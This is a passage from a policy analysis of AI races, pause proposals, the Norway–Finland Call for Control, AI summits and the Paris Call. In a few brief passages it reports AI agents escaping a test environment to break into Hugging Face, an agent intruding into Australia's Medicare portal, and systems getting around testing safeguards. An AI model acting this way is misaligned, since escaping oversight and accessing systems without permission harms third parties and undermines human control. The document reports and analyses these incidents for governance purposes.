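Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Real governments can revise their choice, or keep developing AI with more attention to safety. A state that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence, which would create a new risk of catastrophe. The researchers expect more competitors to make a moratorium harder. They also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although a president may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest.

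The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. These facts matter little for the formulas, which anyone can check, but more for the claim that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. The evidence for that claim is mostly expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government testing institutes from 2023 on. Some later events point the other way. Britain renamed its institute in 2025 to emphasise security, and the American one had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. Roussel and colleagues themselves say the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

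### Whether knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

Early disclosure probably makes a preventive attack less likely, but it could also lead rivals to take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams of differing ability. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team whose capability minus its level of safety is highest builds the AI first. A disaster is more likely the more safety the winner gave up.

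They compare three situations. In one, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In another, each team knows only its own capability. In the last, every team knows everyone's. Hostility runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capability runs from 0 to a maximum, and a higher maximum means that skill matters more and cutting corners helps less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

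| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, hostility 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, hostility 1, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, hostility 0.5, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, hostility 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. A reckless winner is therefore unlikely, since it would have to be weak and still beat every other team. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than a weak team winning. The exception in the bottom row comes from a race where skill matters little and the teams are only moderately hostile.

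Complete ignorance is the safest situation in the model, but governments can hardly return to it. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to it in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. By 2026 developers were publishing test results for their models, so they and their governments had a much better idea of how their models compared.

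The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). They call a race decisive if even a small lead makes victory very likely. They find that decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive. When luck matters more, two close rivals gain less by cutting corners, and rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less.

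Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States rushed to build its own and learned only in 1961 that it had 40 missiles against the Soviet Union's 4. Better information might have prevented some of that rush.

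The satellite race shows the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet progress and given the American satellite programme little urgency. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in full public view in October 1957, he made the programme a priority, and it put a satellite into orbit four months after Sputnik. These cases illustrate the mechanism but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as examples. The missile case also fits the model loosely, since the Americans mainly built too many missiles, whereas the model is about giving up safety.

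A race becomes more decisive as its participants learn what success requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. AI could follow the same path if developers learned exactly how much computing power superintelligence needs. Publishing each side's progress would then be more dangerous than earlier in the race.

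Neither model includes the option of agreeing to stop. The competitors can only choose how carefully to race, so information can't help them trust each other. In a trust dilemma, a government also needs to know whether its rival has stopped. Two governments could try to share whether they had stopped without revealing how close each had come to superintelligence. This would give them the benefit of openness with less of the pressure of knowing a rival is close behind.

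### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing is self-defeating. They warn that rivals might attack before the project was finished. Even if it were finished, its developers might lose control of the system, and a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own country.

The case for racing depends on gaining a decisive military advantage, which requires a leap in AI too fast for rivals to match. Katzke and Futerman expect the risk of losing control of the AI to be highest during such a leap.

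Winning a race to protect American democracy from China would also put that democracy at risk from within. The company, project leader or part of the security establishment in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a government might still choose to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, which would be catastrophic. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will choose the 10 per cent risk.

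But the 20 per cent figure depends partly on what the United States does. The United States would reverse its decision if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 per cent. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. An American government that treats China's decision as fixed may therefore make a Chinese superintelligence more likely.

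For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman consider the race a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The earlier example required 61 per cent confidence at one level of risk and 19 per cent at another, so Washington and Beijing can't use any of these figures to judge how much trust they need. But the figures support Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification doesn't have to be perfect, since a state that stands to lose enough in a race can cooperate despite considerable doubt.

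Their argument applies to projects aimed at superintelligence. A country could give those up and still compete in medical AI, robotics or most military software. This makes the proposal easier for governments to accept, provided they can agree where ordinary AI development ends.

### Tabletop exercises

The models assume that governments calculate well and care mainly about their own survival. Tabletop exercises show how experienced people reason when they have little time and incomplete information. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

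Several of its reports share the title *Infinite Potential*. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe the format. Participants face an acute crisis for American national or economic security that is also a sign of where AI is heading. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads them through what the crisis means. Other reports give the number of runs:

| Scenario | Runs | Players and task |
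|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack | 4 | Players act as the president's senior national security advisers and recommend a response |
| An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic | 10 | 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject experts respond to the misuse of AI in biology |

Two reports titled *Infinite Potential* describe these exercises, one on the cyberattack (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) and one on the virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). Such exercises can reveal that officials lack a plan, or that two departments each expect the other to act. They can't show how often two governments would race or cooperate, because all the players advise the American side.

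In Intelligence Rising, another tabletop exercise, players take the roles of the United States and China and of developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu.

Such games are more useful for discovering what officials overlook than for predicting what they will choose. If players raced nine times out of ten, it would not follow that real governments had a 90 per cent chance of racing. The designers decide how fast AI improves and how well sabotage works, and players may be bolder because nobody will die if they are wrong. An American expert who plays a Chinese leader may be acting out an American idea of China. Rich Girven of RAND, writing about RAND's exercises, calls the policy field "still largely speculative".

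### Governments that disagree about the danger

Governments in a real race would have to estimate the probability of disaster beforehand, whereas players in a crisis exercise know that it has begun. The main objection to the moratorium models is that these estimates might differ widely. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and Roussel and colleagues use the same value for each state's loss from a catastrophe. Both papers list differing beliefs as a subject for future work.

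Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ enough to change a government's choice. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent, while their own figure for a broader range of catastrophes is 15 per cent. In the worked example, a government would race against a rival that had stopped if it believed the 5 per cent figure, but not if it believed the 15 per cent figure.

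Suppose government A believes that one racer creates a 10 per cent risk and two create 12 per cent, while government B believes the figures are 6 and 8 per cent. A would stop if it could trust B to stop, but B prefers to race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, because it values racing against B at -98 and stopping alone at -145. B's lower estimate of the risk is therefore enough to start a race that both governments expect to leave them worse off than if both had stopped.

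An agreement could still serve both. B expects -57 from a race between them and 20 from a mutual stop, so it has reason to sign. But B expects 34 if it cheats and A doesn't notice. If A does notice and starts racing again, B again expects -57. B will therefore keep the agreement if it thinks the chance of being caught is more than about 15 per cent, assuming that A can catch up after discovering the cheating. If B expected to keep a large lead even then, the threat of a renewed race would not be enough to stop it from cheating.

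Some disagreements about the risk are too large for such an agreement to work. If B put the risk from two racers below about 0.5 per cent, it would value the race at more than 20 and would have no reason to accept a mutual stop, however good the inspections were. A would have to offer B something else or persuade it that the danger was greater.

A government can't find out what another government believes about the danger of AI simply by asking. A country that is behind gains time if the leading country stops, so it has reason to sound alarmed even if it isn't, while a leading country that wants to continue has reason to sound confident. A government's statements about the danger are therefore weak evidence of what it believes, unless it also gives something up, such as by opening its own data centres to inspection or delaying one of its own projects.

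## Calls for a pause, and what governments have asked for

A demand that another country stop developing AI is precise only if it specifies what should stop, for how long, on what condition and who would check. Private groups have tried to answer these questions since 2023. In September 2026 about twenty governments jointly asked for testing, common standards and perhaps a new international institution, but not for a pause.

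### Appeals from scientists and public figures

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked the laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't pause quickly. Training compute was doubling roughly every six months, so a six-month pause would have delayed about one doubling. No leading laboratory announced that it would comply. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

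The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The signatories included ten Nobel Prize winners, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) adds that the agreement was to build on and enforce existing international frameworks and the companies' voluntary commitments. Developers could keep training larger models as long as they observed the agreed limits.

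The campaign endorsed no particular red line, as CoinGeek noted, but it gave examples. States could ban letting AI systems decide on nuclear launches, using them for mass surveillance, or the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. Such lines can be hard to apply. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. Nobody had released the agents on purpose, and Hugging Face is not clearly critical infrastructure, so lawyers could dispute whether the agents had crossed the third line.

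The Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI published in October 2025, went further than either earlier appeal. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The ban would have no fixed end date. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, so if one expert in four still objected, supporters and opponents could dispute whether the condition had been met.

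| Appeal | What should stop | For how long | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refused |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Particular uses and behaviours, which governments would choose | No end date | Governments, through an international agreement |
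| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not stated |

The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that on 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of this above 10 per cent. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, and Musk called for slower development.

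Amodei made his case in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but if it slows down alone, it may lose customers and researchers to rivals, so the other two steps need the agreement of competitors and governments. A slowdown would also tend to preserve the leader's advantage, so rivals have reason to be suspicious when a leading company proposes one.

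### How Norway and Finland came to write the Call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, reacted to these warnings within days. He said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). By 16 September he was in close contact with colleagues abroad and ready to raise AI at the UN General Assembly.

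His comparison explains why he felt he had to act, but a government that steps in against an arms maker usually controls the factory, or at least the export licence. Norway cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco as it can a Norwegian missile plant.

On 21 September, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their joint appeal in New York. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), opens with the benefits of AI, then refers to recent cases in which capable systems got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. It says AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control" and its development must comply with international law.

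The Call makes three requests:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment. Qualified independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trustworthy evaluation.
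- **UN member states** should build on existing international arrangements and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed levels of capability.

The request about regional access would give countries without an institute like AISI a second opinion on a model, but not the model itself.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no capability thresholds. The Call's request that companies adopt "mandatory" tests is also oddly worded, because each company can bind only itself. A government would have to pass a law to make the tests mandatory for a company's competitors too, and the Call does not commit its signatories to do so.

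### Who signed

Leaders or ministers of 20 countries had signed when the Call appeared:

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
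| Elsewhere | Australia, Canada, Singapore |

Ursula von der Leyen also signed as president of the European Commission. The press release that accompanied the Call, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and von der Leyen represents no single country. Many reports mistakenly give 22 as the number of countries. The Call stayed open to others, and a day later the Dutch government published a version with 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

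Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* adds Italy and Poland. Only eight of the EU's 27 members were original signatories, so von der Leyen's signature doesn't mean the EU's governments had agreed.

Governments that did not sign were not necessarily opposed. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued for stronger controls on AI at the UN the same week. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies. British ministers were also trying to recover AISI's early access to American models at the time, which may have made them reluctant to sign something the American government had not. In November Britain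 and Norway issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance.

The signatories had different reasons to join. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that effective safeguards require international cooperation because the risks cross borders. Australia had a more immediate reason, though its prime minister may have signed for other reasons. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had told the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had got into the Medicare portal in June. A duty to share reports of serious incidents is meant for cases like this.

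### Why the Call is not a pause

Suppose an American company builds a model that can do most of the company's AI research. Under the Call's proposals, independent evaluators would test the model before the company deployed it. The Call doesn't define deployment. If it means release to customers, the company could use the model internally for months, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, before anyone had to test it.

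The Call doesn't say that a model's release would be blocked if evaluators gained access and found it dangerous, although a government could write that into its own law. Even then, the company could keep training its next model, because the ban would apply only to the finished one.

If the model had crossed an agreed threshold, the proposed institution would call the states together. They could then agree on a pause or ask for another report. The Call doesn't specify how many states would have to agree, or whether the company would have to stop work while they talked. A pause would instead require the company to stop at the threshold and get permission to continue.

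"Control" doesn't imply a pause either. A government can demand that people be able to switch a system off and still let developers build more capable systems as fast as they like. Coxon and Hubinger doubted that people can keep control at that speed. Støre came closest to their concern in the Finnish press release, where he said the most advanced models must develop at a pace that allows people to stay in control of them. That is an argument for a slowdown if the current pace is too fast, but the text he signed contains no such demand.

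Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that governments don't divert material to weapons. It can't shut down a reactor or stop a weapons programme, but it can refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. None of those five had signed the Call when it appeared. An AI agency built the same way could announce that a country had crossed a threshold, but the United States and China, the two countries most likely to cross one, could veto any punishment.

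Stubb would prefer an IAEA-like agency within the UN system, but told Politico he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN. He was probably thinking of President Trump, who distrusts the organisation. Støre hoped that the G7 and the British G20 presidency would take up the matter, because both groups are more focused than the UN. The G20 also includes the United States and China, without which such an agency would have few frontier models to inspect.

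The Call could still make a later pause easier. If two governments are each willing to stop provided the other does, they need a way to check, and an institution able to verify compliance could provide one. Agreed thresholds would also settle what counts as dangerous before either government had a particular model to defend. States might accept these measures now because they would give up little by doing so, and the measures would be ready if states later became frightened enough to stop. But governments might treat the measures as a substitute for stopping and spend years negotiating them while the models improve.

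### Governments that have asked for a full pause

No government asked for a pause by signing the Call, and the reports of that week in New York mention no government that formally demanded one. Those reports cover only one week and mostly the larger countries, so a small state could have demanded a pause elsewhere without much notice.

In *AI 2027*, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. None of those four countries was an original signatory of the much milder Call. The scenario is somewhat closer to the record on Europe, since eleven of the twenty countries in New York were European, not counting Türkiye, but they asked for oversight rather than a pause. The comparison isn't quite fair to the scenario, because its summits follow the leaked memo about Agent-4, which was more frightening than the Hugging Face attack, alarming as that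 was.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres went a little further than the Call in his speeches. On 16 September he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He welcomed the Call on the day it appeared, and the next day he asked world leaders for the "responsible pacing" of AI. That could mean a slowdown, but he has no power to impose one.

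### What critics wanted instead

Some campaigners thought the Call asked for too little. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' concern on behalf of FLI, which he heads, but said that every country should act at once through its own laws. He proposed that governments:

- license AI systems before developers build them and again before release
- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if the harm is serious
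- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems
- exclude companies from their markets if they don't meet basic safety requirements.

The halt is a partial pause, since developers could keep building other kinds of AI. It is also the hardest of the four proposals for most countries to carry out. Finland, for example, can ban recursive self-improvement within its borders, but no leading developer does it there. To affect a laboratory in California, Finland would have to use the last proposal and block the company's products until the company stopped. It would also need a way to find out what the laboratory was doing internally.

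AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected to the Call's emphasis on a new global institution. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that society was losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He wanted the EU and the US government to enforce existing laws, including those against computer attacks. He thought prison terms for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

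Spielkamp is right about the time, and a government can enforce its own law without Chinese or American consent. But hacking laws usually require intent, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. A claim for damages would be easier, because it could rest on carelessness. Neither legal action would work against a company that was building something dangerous but had not yet hurt anyone, which is the situation a pause is meant to address.

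### What states without frontier developers can do

Most of the signatories have no frontier AI development of their own, so they would lose very little if it stopped. If they demanded a pause, Washington could suspect them of wanting time to catch up. The list of signatories partly supports this suspicion. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and France, the home of Mistral, had not signed even the milder Call, and most of the countries that had signed have no comparable developer. Canada, which has Cohere, and the United Arab Emirates, which has invested heavily in AI, are exceptions.

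A government can have good reason to demand a pause even if it would give up nothing itself. A country with no AI laboratory may still have hospitals that an escaped agent could disrupt. When India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, India had no bomb to give up, but fallout could still reach it. The more practical objection is that the country developing AI can ignore such a demand. How easily it can do so depends on what other countries can withhold.

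The most obvious way for governments to put pressure on a developer is to restrict access to their markets. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The law covers the whole EU, including the 19 members that had not signed.

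Access to a market can be valuable enough to make a developer accept testing, but not a pause. In an invented example, a developer earns 20 of every 100 dollars in the countries that make a demand. If they require tests that cost it 5 dollars, it will comply. If they require it to stop training new models, and it expects to lose 40 dollars to rivals that continue, it will leave those countries. But if all its rivals faced the same requirement and it expected them to comply, stopping might cost it only 10 dollars, and it would do better to stop. A group of middle powers therefore has a better chance of securing a pause if it makes the same demand of every developer at once, including Chinese ones, and can check that they all comply.

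Excluding a developer would also hurt the countries that did it, because their firms would lose access to its models. European governments objected to the American cut-off in June, so they would find it hard to explain to voters why they were cutting off access themselves, unless they had a replacement ready or something had gone badly wrong.

ASML's lithography machines give the Netherlands more leverage. Prime Minister Rob Jetten signed the Call, which doesn't mention chips, but the Dutch could threaten to withhold machines until developers accepted inspections. Because the threat would risk American retaliation, Washington would take it as better evidence of Dutch fears than any signature. Withholding machines would put pressure on developers slowly, so it suits a demand for inspections over several years better than a demand for an emergency stop.

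Countries without developers also matter because, if the United States and China agreed to a pause, a company could try to continue its work in a country that had not joined and had enough chips and electricity. The United Arab Emirates could have enough chips under its import agreement with Washington, so its refusal to host such work would help a pause hold. The signatories could promise not to take in developers fleeing a pause. Most of them would give up little today by doing so, and the promise would remove one excuse for not stopping, which is that the work would go on elsewhere.

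The signatories could carry out some of the Call among themselves, without Washington's permission. They could share reports of AI incidents on their own networks and require independent tests of any model sold in their countries. Australia could begin by giving the others its records of the Medicare intrusion. A developer might respond to a testing requirement by releasing its models later in those countries, or not at all, so governments that imposed one would risk delayed or lost access in exchange for the control they had asked for.

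## What summits and joint declarations produce

Since 2023, governments that want shared tests or incident reports have mostly used summits to seek agreement on them. Nearly everything they sign there is voluntary. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of past and proposed agreements, finds that many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Some summits have still led governments to set up institutes that can test a model instead of relying on the developer's claims.

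### How an AI summit works

The AI summits have no permanent secretariat. A government offers to host the next one, chooses its theme and decides whom to invite. Britain invited a small group to the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and focused on the dangers of frontier models. France brought participants from more than 100 countries to Paris for the third, in February 2025, and also used the summit to raise money. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* puts the French investment commitment at $112 billion.

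Before the meeting, the host's officials usually draft a declaration and send it to the other governments, which ask for changes. If a government objects to a sentence, the host can delete it or go without that government's signature. A host that wants many signatories therefore tends to produce a declaration that commits them to little. The host can also put a stricter promise in a separate document for a smaller group, as Britain and South Korea did for AI companies in Seoul in 2024.

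Summit declarations are political promises. Parliaments don't vote on them, and courts can't enforce them. They also leave out military uses of AI, which rivals fear most. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from the AI Action Summit in Paris, covers only civil uses, as the earlier summits did, so a government can sign it and keep building AI weapons without breaking its promise.

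The host of the next summit largely determines whether anyone checks the promises made at the last one. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but RUSI notes that the French programme included no follow-up. Companies that had missed the deadline therefore didn't have to explain why at the summit.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed | Notable absences | What it left behind |
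|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None among the leading AI powers | British and American testing institutes, a promise by developers to cooperate on testing, an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU; 16 companies signed separate commitments | China | A network of national institutes, company safety frameworks |
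| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The United States and Britain | An observatory of AI's energy use, a coalition for sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | None among the leading AI powers | Voluntary company pledges on sharing usage data and testing models in more languages |

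A declaration can attract many signatories without committing them to much. The New Delhi declaration, which dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI, had about three times as many signatories as Bletchley's. Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Britain found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit he was not there to talk about AI safety, and many observers suspected that the US government disliked the statement's language on diversity. The list of Paris signatories that Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) published includes 22 of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley. The six missing are Britain, the United States, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye.

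The scientific report promised at the Bletchley summit is the clearest example of a summit commitment that was met. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led about 100 experts who summarised the evidence on AI's risks. They published the first full edition in January 2025 and another a year later. At the Paris summit, where banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", the French hosts gave the report little attention.

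Developers have kept the testing promise less consistently. AISI has tested many models before release, but the promise was voluntary, so Britain could only lobby for access when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

The Seoul declaration called for a network of national institutes to evaluate AI. By July 2024, six of the ten signatory countries had named one, according to LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025). France launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, more than eight months after signing and ten days before it hosted the Paris summit. INESIA has no legal status of its own. It brings together four existing French bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, and mainly gives advice. Germany, which also signed, still had no comparable institute at the end of 2025.

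INESIA was slow to start, but LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026) describes eleven projects planned for 2026 and 2027, including testing tools for at least 16 French regulators and methods for evaluating AI agents. According to the article, the public usually has to rely on developers' own assessments of the gravest risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. INESIA wants to provide a counterweight to those assessments, though its plans don't guarantee access to unreleased American models.

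The companies' commitments in Seoul came closer to a pause than any of the governments' declarations. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks shortly before the Paris summit, which was the deadline and may have hurried some of them.

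Under the commitments, each company sets its own limit and judges whether its models have reached it. Suppose a company promises to stop if a model can attack a power grid without human help. In tests, the model completes nine of the ten steps but needs an engineer's help with the last. The company can say it has kept its promise, while a government whose grid is at risk might think the model is already too dangerous. The commitments give that government no way to overrule the company.

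### At the United Nations

The UN can reach countries that summit hosts leave out. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at that meeting had never taken part in a discussion on AI (Noroeste, *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*). Delegates also discussed sharing AI chips among countries in the same region, but this remains a proposal.

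The panel has pointed out a gap in the tests that wealthy countries run. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A ministry in Barbados therefore can't assume that British or American test results hold for its own citizens. Small countries can help fill this gap because they have the speakers to test models in their own languages and don't need a frontier laboratory.

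The Security Council has more power than either body because, barring a veto, it can order sanctions that bind every UN member. On 23 September 2026, under a French presidency, its fifteen members heard from the heads of leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned that frontier models had developed capabilities nobody had anticipated. The briefing placed no obligation on any company or state.

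Leaders' interest in AI has grown. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in September, compared with three in 2017. By November, 32 countries and the European Commission had signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call for Control, up from 20 countries at its launch, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

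### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video, to continue the talks that governments and AI companies had held at the G7 summit in Evian in June. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which Macron's office presented as the first declaration of its kind to include commitments from AI companies. That description leaves out the commitments companies made in Seoul, which the Call itself lists among the work it builds on.

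The first six countries to sign were France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) names the ten companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, including LawZero, which Bengio founded.

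The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but were not among the first six signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an initial signatory, but the Canadian government's list doesn't include it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that China, Google and Meta had not signed either.

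The signatories agreed on the need for a predictable regulatory framework, for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and verification, and for rigorous evaluation standards. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, gives the fullest account of what each group promised:

| Who | Promise |
|---|---|
| Developers of advanced models | Publish known capabilities, limits and risks; help qualified independent experts evaluate the models; build in ways to shut them down; strengthen internal oversight |
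| Governments | Clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders; open confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| Governments, developers and researchers together | Build a common framework for evaluation; publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository; improve early warnings of serious incidents |

The evaluations are meant to test whether a system could be misused for cyberattacks or for nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, and whether people could lose control of it. A shared repository of results could help governments that have no testing institute. A Kenyan official, for example, could compare two models in the same format, whereas today each developer chooses what to report. But the repository's usefulness depends heavily on who decides which results are sensitive. The United States classifies its own tests of cyber capability,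 so the repository may have the least information about cyberattacks, the danger that worried governments most in 2026.

Like the Call for Control, the Paris Call doesn't ask anyone to pause. The shutdown promise is also limited, because no developer can switch off a stolen copy running elsewhere or an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

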